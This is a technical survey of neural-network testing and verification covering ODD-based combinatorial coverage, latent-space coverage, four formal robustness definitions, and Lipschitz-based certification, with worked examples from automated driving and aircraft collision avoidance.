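There may be no correct threshold. In the example network, with a threshold of 1, the input (1, 0.5) activates h1 but not h2, giving 50 per cent coverage. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing ones by ten changes the outputs of h1 and h2 to 15 and 5, which raises coverage to 100 per cent, although the network still computes the same function. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, but that single input then gives full coverage. The ranges in k-multisection coverage scale with the outputs, which also avoids the problem, but the tester has to choose k.

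Setting a pass mark for coverage would require evidence that networks tested to that score have few enough faults left to meet the component's acceptance standard. The correlations between coverage and errors are too weak and unstable to provide that evidence. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on real faults that developers have made, or on artificial faults where real ones are lacking, and say that no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet.

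## Coverage of the operating conditions

Engineers can also measure coverage outside the network, by counting the situations in which they have tested it. They take the list of situations from the operational design domain (ODD). If a car has to work in rain and at night, and none of the test pictures shows a rainy night, the gap is easy to understand, and a driver can fill it by taking pictures on a rainy night.

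Unlike neuron counts, coverage of the operating conditions is linked to requirements. It also works without access to the model's weights. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) points out that buyers such as governments often acquire a model without the rights to its inner workings. However, combinations of conditions soon become too numerous to test, and a list of conditions describes an image only crudely.

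### From conditions to cells

The engineers name the parameters that describe the operating conditions, such as weather or road surface, and divide each into a few values or ranges. Every combination of values or ranges, one from each parameter, is a cell. They then sort the tests into cells and count the tests in each. They can do the same with the training data.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). Their combinations make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells. The method only works if every picture has a label for each condition, so someone has to record the weather and the road as well as the objects in the picture.

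Eighteen cells are easy to fill, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Testers therefore usually cover only combinations of a few parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so pairwise coverage requires only 1,125 combinations. Each test sets a value for every parameter and so covers 45 of these combinations, which means that full pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests. Covering three parameters at a time requires 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations.

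The general measure is t-way combinatorial coverage:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations of values that appear in the data D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The road example has 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs of values. A picture of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curvy tarmac road together cover six of them. Adding a picture of a cloudy, curvy mud road raises this to nine, or 43 per cent, although the three pictures fill just three of the 18 cells, or 17 per cent.

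The case for counting small combinations comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a series of studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Engineers who write tests by judgement alone tend to miss combinations. Nearly 7,500 tests of software for a NASA spacecraft missed some pairs. Handwritten tests at the train maker Bombardier Transportation covered 78.6 per cent of pairs on average, 57 per cent of triples and 13 per cent of six-way combinations.

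Failures of automated cars can also depend on several conditions at once. *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn's slide presentation to the US nuclear regulator, quotes a report of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In another case, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the direction of the sun and the shifting angle of the car. But these cases don't establish that most failures of neural networks involve as few factors as failures of ordinary programs do.

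### Weights and constraints

Plain pairwise coverage requires one data point for a pedestrian in fog and one for an empty road in sunshine. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* lets experts require more data for the conditions they consider important. They give each value a weight, and the product of the weights is the number of data points that a combination needs. If fog and pedestrians each have a weight of 3, the data must include nine pictures of pedestrians in fog. The score for combinations of k parameters is

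cov_k(D) = Σ_c min(n(c), W(c)) / Σ_c W(c)

where c runs over all possible combinations of values for every choice of k parameters, n(c) is the number of data points with combination c, and W(c) is the number required. Because of the minimum, surplus pictures of sunny roads cannot make up for missing pictures of fog.

Weights can change the score considerably. In one of the paper's examples, three parameters with three values each form 27 cells, and six data points fall into three of them. With all weights equal to 1, coverage is 3/27, or 11 per cent. Tripling the weight of one value in each of two parameters raises the number of required data points to 75. The same six points then supply five of these, and coverage falls to 7 per cent. (The paper prints 1/13 instead of 5/75, apparently a slip.)

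The experts can also rule out impossible combinations, which are then removed from the total. The paper illustrates this with a detector for vehicles ahead and six conditions: weather, road shape, number of lanes, current lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming one. These give 70 pairs of values, but a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so 69 remain. Five pictures already existed. The tool selected six more sets of conditions, each time picking the one that raised coverage most, and a driving simulator produced the pictures.

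The resulting eleven pictures achieved full pairwise coverage, but they are too few to justify accepting a detector. The six conditions form 72 possible cells, and at least 61 of them were empty. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes this kind of coverage as "a relative form of completeness". In the paper's outline of a safety argument, it supports the claim that the data cover the operating scenarios. Developers need separate evidence that the labels are correct and that the network performs well in each scenario.

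### The ODD of a collision-avoidance system

Real ODDs are longer than these examples and take more work to write. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) derived two ODDs at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Existing systems look up the advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One network advises on climbing and descending, the other on turning.

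The European aviation regulator, EASA, requires one description of operating conditions for the whole system and a more detailed one for each machine-learning component. It calls the first an operational domain and the second an operational design domain (ODD), whereas the car industry uses "ODD" for the whole vehicle. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) writes both descriptions as tables. Each row lists an attribute, its range and unit, and whether it is included or excluded. The component's table also lists the distribution of the data and the sensor that supplies them.

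To get from one to the other, the team first dropped the attributes irrelevant to a given network. They then converted the rest into quantities the network can take as input. The vertical network, for example, needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers the last 60 seconds before they come too close, so the relevant difference is at most 10,000 feet. Finally, the team added properties of the sensors and the pilot, and searched an existing data set for attributes they had missed, but found none.

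| Attribute | Whole system | Vertical network | Horizontal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | −10,000 to 10,000 ft, relative to the other aircraft | Not listed |
| Distance to the other aircraft | Not listed | Not listed | 0 to 122,000 ft |
| Vertical rate | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Not listed |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Not listed | 0 to 600 knots |
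| Turn rate the aircraft can achieve | At least 3° per second | Not listed | At least 3° per second |
| Pilot reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | Not listed | None | None |

The full table for the horizontal network lists 18 attributes. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the MLEAP research consortium, has only six: the time remaining, the distance, the two speeds and two angles. Werner and colleagues consider the shorter list insufficient because it omits the aircraft's ability to turn, which can change the best advice, and would allow helicopters in the data.

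A more detailed ODD is harder to cover. Of the 18 attributes, seven have a single permitted value and one, the flight rules, has two. Dividing each of the other ten into five ranges gives 1,225 pairs of values, excluding the seven fixed attributes. The six-attribute list, divided the same way, gives 375. Data that cover every pair on the shorter list can therefore leave large gaps on the longer one, so a high coverage score may only reflect an ODD with few attributes.

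The fixed attributes can also hide gaps. Werner and colleagues assume, in line with earlier research, that the pilot reacts instantly, and they treat GPS as error-free. Simulated encounters that share these assumptions achieve full coverage of both attributes without testing a slow pilot.

### Where cell counts mislead

One passing test does not show that a cell is safe. Suppose a network misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of the pictures that belong to a cell. A randomly chosen picture then has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and it takes 29 such pictures before the chance that they all pass falls below 5 per cent. One test per cell is more informative for an ordinary program, because the same combination of inputs usually triggers the same fault every time.

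Pictures also vary in ways that are not on any parameter list. In the vehicle detector example, the six conditions do not include the colour of the vehicle ahead, so a tester could cover every cell without showing the network a white truck against a bright sky. Adding vehicle colour would fix this case, but only if someone thinks of it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on planning software for automated vehicles, describes a partial check by de Gelder and colleagues. They measure how much of the ODD the recorded driving scenarios cover, and separately how much of the recorded driving fits into the catalogue of scenario categories. A low figure on the second measure means the catalogue is missing something that happens on the road.

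Correlated parameters make some cells impossible to fill. The 122,000 feet in the horizontal ODD is about the distance two aircraft close in 60 seconds when flying towards each other at 600 knots each. If one flies at less than 120 knots, they can close at most about 73,000 feet in that time, so no test can combine a speed in the bottom fifth of its range with a distance in the top fifth. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their tables can't express ranges that depend on one another, so a coverage tool that relied on the tables alone would report this pair as a permanent gap.

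Physical limits can also reduce the number of operating states to cover. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) distinguishes the full number of states from a smaller effective number, which excludes states that constraints rule out or that a model need not tell apart. With wearable motion sensors, for example, correcting for the device's orientation makes many states equivalent.

Inferring from the data which combinations of conditions are impossible is risky. Kuhn and colleagues mention a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather in sunshine, but no snow in sunshine. Snow in sunshine does occur, and the glare could well confuse a camera. A tester who assumes that the data contain every relevant combination will still report 100 per cent coverage, because only the combinations in the data are counted in the total.

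The choice of ranges can determine the coverage score even when the tests and the network stay the same. A test with ten parameters contains 45 pairs of values, so twenty tests contain at most 900 different pairs. If each parameter has two ranges, there are 180 pairs of ranges to cover, and the tests can cover them all. With five ranges they can cover at most 80 per cent, and with ten ranges at most 20 per cent. An engineer can at least justify a boundary by pointing to real conditions, for instance by starting a new range at the sun angle where glare begins.

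### Whether unfamiliar combinations lead to errors

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech have used combinations to compare data sets with each other instead of with a complete list. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced the measure, set difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

If S is the training data and T the test data, this measure is the share of t-way combinations in the test data that do not occur in the training data. A value of 0 means that the training data contain all of these combinations, and 1 means that they contain none. The measure rises as coverage gets worse, despite its name.

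Kuhn compares the pairs of feature values in two data sets to explain why a model lost performance on new data. The models detected aeroplanes in satellite pictures, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on the northern pictures, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did not lose performance on the southern ones. The researchers described each picture by 12 features, each divided into three ranges. Of the pairs of values in the northern set, 12 per cent were missing from the southern set, while only 2 per cent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The southern model therefore met more unfamiliar pairs when tested on the other region. This fits the theory that unfamiliar combinations reduce performance, but it is a single comparison between two data sets.

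Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each picture by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the picture is, and its region in an autoencoder's latent space. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. Those numbers are the picture's position in the latent space, which the team reduced to two dimensions and divided into 25 squares.

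Pictures with unfamiliar pairs were clearly harder for the network:

| Rotation | Accuracy, all pairs seen in training | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Unfamiliar pairs help to find difficult inputs, but a picture with only familiar pairs can still get a wrong answer. At 45 degrees, 8,317 of the 10,000 pictures contained only familiar pairs, and these pictures accounted for about three-quarters of the errors.

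The results for whole data sets are less convincing. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 99 to 17 per cent, and the share of training pairs missing from the test pictures rose steadily from 0 to 28 per cent. But the share of test pairs missing from training, which explained the aeroplane result, varied between 5 and 10 per cent across the rotated sets without a clear trend, so it could not have predicted the network's failure.

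Cody and colleagues present their correlation as refuting the 2019 study by Zenan Li and colleagues, but both findings can be true because Li's team measured neurons.

In a later pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at how often combinations occur in the training data. They reason that a network learns through repetition, so one example of a combination may not be enough to influence it. They varied the balance of combinations in an open data set and trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on it. Imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. If this also holds for neural networks, a developer can't assume that balancing the counts in the cells will improve the component.

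### Coverage in a learned space

The digit experiment worked only because of the autoencoder. In initial trials without the latent region, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotating a picture hardly affects the other factors. The listed parameters did not include rotation, and the autoencoder's latent space partly made up for the omission.

Several proposals measure coverage entirely in such a space. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides each latent variable into k equally likely sections and requires a test in every combination of sections. This needs no labels for weather or road surface, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of latent variables. Ten variables with five sections each again give 9,765,625 cells. Input Distribution Coverage, described in *TEASMA* (2023), avoids this by counting combinations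 of only a few variables at a time. It also excludes test inputs that look unlike the training data, which neuron coverage would count.

A latent space can also help produce new tests, because the second half of an autoencoder turns points in the space back into pictures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a space to generate inputs that are close to the training data but not copies.

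The drawback is that the score now depends on another trained model, the autoencoder. Its developers cannot control what each latent variable represents. One variable might track pen-stroke thickness while another mixes brightness with background, so an engineer who finds an empty cell may not know which images to collect. Retraining the autoencoder can also rearrange the cells and change the score of the same tests.

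The learned space also has gaps where its training data does. An autoencoder that has never processed a picture of snow is not trained to represent snow in a region of its own. A method that excludes unfamiliar inputs may then reject snowy pictures as invalid, and the tests can reach full coverage without including snow, even if the ODD explicitly requires it.

Results from Cody and colleagues suggest that latent regions work better when combined with named factors. In a second analysis, they counted a picture as uncovered if its region contained any picture with an unfamiliar pair. The difference in accuracy between covered and uncovered pictures at 45 degrees shrank from 31 percentage points to 16. At 75 and 90 degrees, the network was more accurate on the pictures counted as uncovered than on the covered ones.

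*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses the last hidden layer of the tested network as the latent space instead of a separate autoencoder. The measurement therefore depends on the tested network again, and the network's errors can distort it. If the network doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow, it may map both to nearly the same point, and a test with the shadow will then appear to cover the pedestrian.

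## Four formal definitions of robustness

A passing test shows that a network gives the right result for one input. Even tests that cover many operating conditions don't show whether the network would give the same answer if a few pixels were slightly brighter. Robustness properties cover every input near a given one. Researchers define these properties in several ways, and a network can satisfy one definition while failing another.

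*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four definitions of robustness. Each applies to the epsilon-ball around a reference input x̂, such as a picture from the data set. The ball contains every input x within a distance ε of x̂. The paper's experiments use the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two pictures as the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows every pixel to change by a tenth of the range at once. The ball may not contain the changes that occur in camera images during use.

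### The definitions and an example

Each definition states a condition that must hold for every x in the ball. Here f(x) is the network's list of scores, and double bars stand for distance.

| Definition | Condition on every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label of x̂ has the highest score in f(x) |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x̂‖ |
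| Strong classification robustness | The score of the correct class in f(x) is greater than η |

Many papers leave out the word "correct" and only require the network to keep whatever label it gives x̂. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al., 2019) defines a robustness property more generally as a pair (I, K), where I is any region of inputs and K is the label that every input in I should get.

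Strong classification robustness is meant for training, which needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights. It uses the score of the correct class, which changes smoothly, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another and so can't guide training.

In the example network, y = max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2), and a positive y means label A. At (1, 0.5), y is 1. With ε = 0.4 in the maximum norm, x1 runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.9. Where x1 ≥ x2, y equals 2 × x2. Elsewhere in the ball, the second term is zero and y equals x1 + x2. Therefore y ranges from 0.2, at x2 = 0.1, to 1.8, at x2 = 0.9 with x1 ≥ 0.9.

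Strong classification robustness needs a score for each class. Suppose that A has the score y and B the score 0, and that the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probability of A is then e^y / (e^y + 1), which ranges from 0.55 to 0.86 in the ball. If A is the correct label, the results are:

| Definition | Parameter | Result at (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | None | Holds, because y stays positive |
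| Standard | δ = 0.5 | Fails, because y moves by up to 0.8 |
| Lipschitz | L = 2 | Holds |
| Lipschitz | L = 1 | Fails. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises y by 0.2 |
| Strong classification | η = 0.52 | Holds |
| Strong classification | η = 0.6 | Fails, because the probability of A can fall to 0.55 |

### Which definition implies which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because no input in the ball is further than ε from the centre. In the example, L = 2 and ε = 0.4 give δ = 0.8, which is exactly how far y can move.

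Standard robustness doesn't imply Lipschitz robustness, because it allows the output to make its whole permitted change over a tiny distance. A score that jumps by 0.4 when a pixel changes by 0.001 is compatible with standard robustness at δ = 0.5 but violates Lipschitz robustness for any L below 400. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness fail Lipschitz robustness for every L. This can't happen in an ordinary ReLU network because, as Anderson and colleagues note, feed-forward and convolutional networks always have some finite L. The two definitions differ in practice only because the engineer fixes L in advance.

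Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. With three classes and η = 0.4, the correct class could meet the bound with a probability of 0.42 while another class has 0.45.

Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other, as Casadio and colleagues illustrate with handwritten digits. Suppose a network gives a clear 7 an 85 per cent probability of being a 7. If a small change to the picture lowers this to 83 per cent, the result satisfies both definitions. If the probability falls to 45 per cent and the label becomes 9, the result violates both. Now suppose an untidy 7 starts at 51 per cent. A rise to 91 per cent keeps the label but violates standard robustness. A fall to 49 per cent that changes the label violates classification robustness but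 satisfies standard robustness, because the probability barely moves.

The example network also shows that label stability and standard robustness can each hold without the other. At (1, 0.5), the label is stable but standard robustness fails for δ = 0.5. At (1, 0.1) with ε = 0.2, y ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, at most 0.4 from its central value of 0.2. Standard robustness therefore holds for δ = 0.5, but the label changes.

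The margin, the winning score's lead over the next one, connects the two definitions. At (1, 0.5), y must fall from 1 to 0 before the label changes, so standard robustness with any δ below 1 would guarantee label A. Lipschitz certification relies on this connection.

### Training for one definition and testing for another

Casadio and colleagues trained networks for different definitions and measured how each did on the others. They used Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a reduced set of German traffic signs, also in ten classes. One network on each data set had only the ordinary loss ℒ. The others minimised

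αℒ + βℒ_C

where ℒ_C is a penalty for violating the chosen definition, α was 1 and β was 0.2. To find violations, an attack algorithm searched the ball around each training picture. The settings were ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52.

The verification tool Marabou then checked the definitions around 200 test pictures. To make this feasible, the networks had a single hidden layer of 30 neurons. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each definition held:

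| Network trained for | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for a single picture, even after training for it.

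Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to verify a weaker one. The standard-robustness columns support this, but the settings exaggerate the effect. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness limits the change in output to 1, whereas the penalty for standard robustness allowed a change of 10. The Lipschitz networks were therefore trained to a limit at least ten times as strict. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

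Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved classification robustness. One possible reason is that Marabou can't handle softmax, so the networks output raw scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities. A raw score above 0.52 doesn't guarantee that a class has the highest score, so strong classification robustness no longer implies classification robustness.

The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness around every picture but kept the correct label around only 34 per cent of them. An engineer can therefore infer little about the labels from a guarantee of standard robustness if δ is large compared with the margins.

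Random testing would have missed most of these failures. When Casadio and colleagues drew random inputs from the balls, 100 per cent satisfied standard robustness and more than 98 per cent satisfied strong classification robustness. Each ball has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a clothing picture, so random sampling rarely hits the directions that lead to failures.

They also tested larger networks, with 100 hidden neurons, by attacking them instead of proving properties. Networks trained for Lipschitz robustness withstood attacks on both Lipschitz and standard robustness better than those trained for standard robustness. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst altered picture that an attack can find, protected best against violations of standard and strong classification robustness. But it reduced accuracy on traffic signs from 92.4 to 83.5 per cent, while the Lipschitz network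 reached 93.1 per cent. Adding altered copies of the training pictures made the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. It helped an 18-layer network, but less than the other methods did.

### Choosing a definition

Casadio and colleagues compare the definitions by how easy they are to interpret, what they assume about the data, and whether developers can train for them.

| Definition | Ease of interpretation | Desirable around every realistic input | Can serve as a training loss |
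|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | High | No | No |
| Standard | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| Lipschitz | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Strong classification | Medium | No | Yes |

Classification robustness is the easiest to interpret because its only parameter is ε. Lipschitz robustness is the hardest because L relates two different kinds of distance, one between inputs and one between outputs. For example, few people could say what it means for the probabilities to change by at most twice the distance between two pictures (L = 2).

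Both classification definitions assume that the reference inputs lie well away from any boundary between classes. If two pictures with different correct labels are close enough for their balls to overlap, as can happen in a data set with many ambiguous pictures, no network can satisfy the definition for both. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart if the network is robust around each. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid this problem because they let the label change where the scores are close.

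For these reasons, Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification definitions and recommend training for Lipschitz robustness and then verifying standard robustness. Most verification research, however, uses classification robustness, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025). That choice makes sense when the rest of the system acts only on the label, as the 34 per cent result from Casadio and colleagues suggests. Standard robustness is a more natural choice for a network that outputs a quantity such as a steering angle, because an engineer can state δ in degrees.

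Adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee that the trained network is robust, whichever definition developers choose. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this method the weakest form of property-based training. Certified training gives stronger guarantees, but usually for a narrower range of properties.

### Local and global robustness

All four definitions are local, so a proof for 10,000 test pictures doesn't cover the next picture from the camera. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that designers usually want to know about all the relevant balls. Global robustness goes further and requires the property around every possible input. For labels, it says that for all x and x′,

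‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x′)

No useful classifier can satisfy this on a connected domain, where a continuous path joins any two inputs. A path from an input with label A to one with label B can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Under the condition, the label can't change at any step, so the second input must also have label A. In the example network, a hundred steps of 0.01 lead from (1, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). The label changes from A to B on the way, so the network isn't globally robust even for ε = 0.01.

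*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this for every classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two labels in use. Its example is a model with one input and five training points. The label changes at 0.6946, and the nearest training point is 0.7. Checking only the training points suggests that the model is robust for any ε below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it isn't robust for any ε.

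They go too far in inferring that certifying robustness is futile and that verification competitions are wrong to declare networks robust. A proof that the label is constant around 0.7 remains true of the inputs it covers, but it would be wrong to present it as a guarantee for inputs that nobody checked.

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out one exception. A classifier can be globally robust if two classes have exactly equal scores throughout a strip of width ε and either label counts as correct there. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a strip.

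Standard and Lipschitz robustness do have workable global versions. The example network's output never changes by more than twice the change in its input, so the network has global standard robustness for ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.8. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies a definition of this kind to all pairs of inputs in a bounded box. Izza and Marques-Silva object that this kind of definition is of little interest for classifiers, because a small change in the scores can still change the label.

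Wurm notes that global Lipschitz robustness is the same as ordinary Lipschitz continuity for any value of ε. The local version is weaker because it compares each input only with the centre of the ball. For example, with the centre at 0 and L = 1, a function may equal 0 at 0, −0.9 at 0.90 and 0.91 at 0.91. Both nonzero values are within the limit, but between 0.90 and 0.91 the output changes by 181 times as much as the input.

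### Repairs for classifiers

A classifier can achieve global robustness if it is allowed to abstain. Under the definition by Leino and colleagues, any two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. Suppose the example network abstains whenever y lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Two inputs with different labels then have values of y more than 0.8 apart. Since y changes at most twice as fast as the input, these inputs are more than 0.4 apart, and the network is globally robust for ε = 0.4. It still labels (1, 0.5) as A, but abstains at (1, 0.1).

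Leino and colleagues build this rule into the network as an extra class. If j is the winning class, the score for abstaining is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) × r)

where Kᵢ is an upper limit on how fast the score of class i can change, and r is ε/2. This is the highest score that a rival could reach if it rose, and the winner fell, as fast as possible over the distance r. The network gives a label only if the winning score is higher still.

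A network that always abstains satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is useful only alongside a measure of how often the network answers correctly. For handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues report correct and certified answers on 63 per cent of pictures at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) objects that the definition can't be used to verify existing classifiers that never learned to abstain, although it also describes how to wrap any classifier in an abstention rule. The rest of the system must also handle abstentions. An emergency braking system, for example, needs a rule for whether to brake when the network gives no answer about the object ahead.

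Another repair uses the network's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires all inputs within ε of a high-confidence input to share its label. This still rules out some harmless cases. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95 per cent confidence, and a small change makes it answer "cat" with 60 per cent. The definition counts this as a violation even if the system ignores every answer below 80 per cent. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a symmetric version, which forbids different labels only if both answers have high confidence.

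A confidence-based property can hold trivially because no input reaches its confidence threshold. Dividing the example network's output by 100 changes no label, but the confidence then never exceeds 0.505 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the property holds trivially for a threshold of 0.6. An engineer therefore also needs to know what share of realistic inputs exceeds the threshold.

A third option requires robustness only for inputs that resemble the data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) measures a Lipschitz constant only in the region of the training samples, so the network's output can still change sharply near class boundaries. Other methods sample inputs from an estimated distribution and give a probabilistic guarantee. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the distribution is estimated from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that an unlikely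 input can still occur. They also know of no clear way to build a distribution into tools that reason about all possible inputs.

### How hard the definitions are to check

Wurm proves that checking classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and the maximum norm, so complexity theory does little to distinguish these local definitions. If the property fails, there is a short proof of the failure that a computer can check quickly, but every known method of deciding whether it fails can take exponential time. The proof lists which neurons are on and which condition the output violates. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly determine whether a matching input exists. For networks without ReLUs, all three problems can be solved quickly.

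A tool for one definition can often handle another. Wurm turns standard robustness into a question about labels by building a larger network that outputs the constant δ and the differences between f(x) and f(x̂) in both directions. Standard robustness holds exactly when no difference exceeds δ.

The choice of distance matters more, because with Euclidean distance the conditions are no longer linear and Wurm's argument for the upper limit on difficulty fails.

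Global standard robustness is in the same complexity class as the local properties, but in practice global properties are much harder to check because the tool has to compare two runs of the network over the whole domain. Athavale and colleagues (2026) report that local tools handle thousands of neurons, whereas the earlier confidence-based method reached only 15 ReLUs. Their new tool, TwoSafe, verified a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 sensor inputs that recognises human activities. For ε = 0.01 and a confidence threshold of 0.9, it proved the symmetric property in about 11 seconds but timed out on the original version. At a threshold of 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

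TwoSafe also verified an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, taking almost two hours at ε = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.7. Although the property is nominally global, the proof covers only a small part of the input space, because three of the five inputs could vary by no more than 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Certification by Lipschitz bounds

Lipschitz bounds avoid this search. If a developer knows a value of L that holds everywhere, a single run of the network yields a radius within which the label can't change. In the maximum norm, each score changes by at most L × r when the input moves by r. In the worst case the winning score falls by that amount and its closest rival rises by as much, so the gap shrinks by 2Lr. The label is therefore safe within the radius

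r = (winning score − next highest score) / (2L)

For Euclidean distance, *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the same formula with √2 in place of 2. In the example network, y is already the difference between the two scores, so the radius is y/L. At (1, 0.5) the radius is 1/2, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with label B.

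It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives a simple upper limit. In the maximum norm, each of the example network's two layers can double a change, so the product is 4, although the true value is 2. The certified radius then shrinks to 0.25, which is too small to confirm robustness at ε = 0.4 even though the property holds. In deep networks the product is usually far too high.

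*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, describes how developers instead build networks with a known L. Most designs limit every layer to L = 1, so the whole network has the same limit. Some methods compute the weights with a formula that can only produce such layers, and others adjust the training steps so that the weights never exceed the limit. Adding a penalty to the loss is simpler but only brings the weights close to the limit. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises violations between training samples and randomly chosen neighbours, and states that this method doesn't guarantee a particular constant.

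Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be correct but useless. A large margin is also uninformative if L is unknown. In one comparison from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2 on a picture, but the margin fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same picture.

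A network is often less steep near realistic inputs, so a single L for the whole input space can certify fewer of them than local values would. Leino and colleagues prove that if local values of L certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with a single global value, though training isn't guaranteed to find it.

These methods work best for convolutional image networks. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that anyone has certified at comparable radii. A transformer's standard attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so no finite L holds for all inputs. Replacement layers with a finite L exist, but so far researchers have used them mainly to stabilise training. More training data helps, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, doubling the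 training set adds about 5 per cent to the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly with a certificate.

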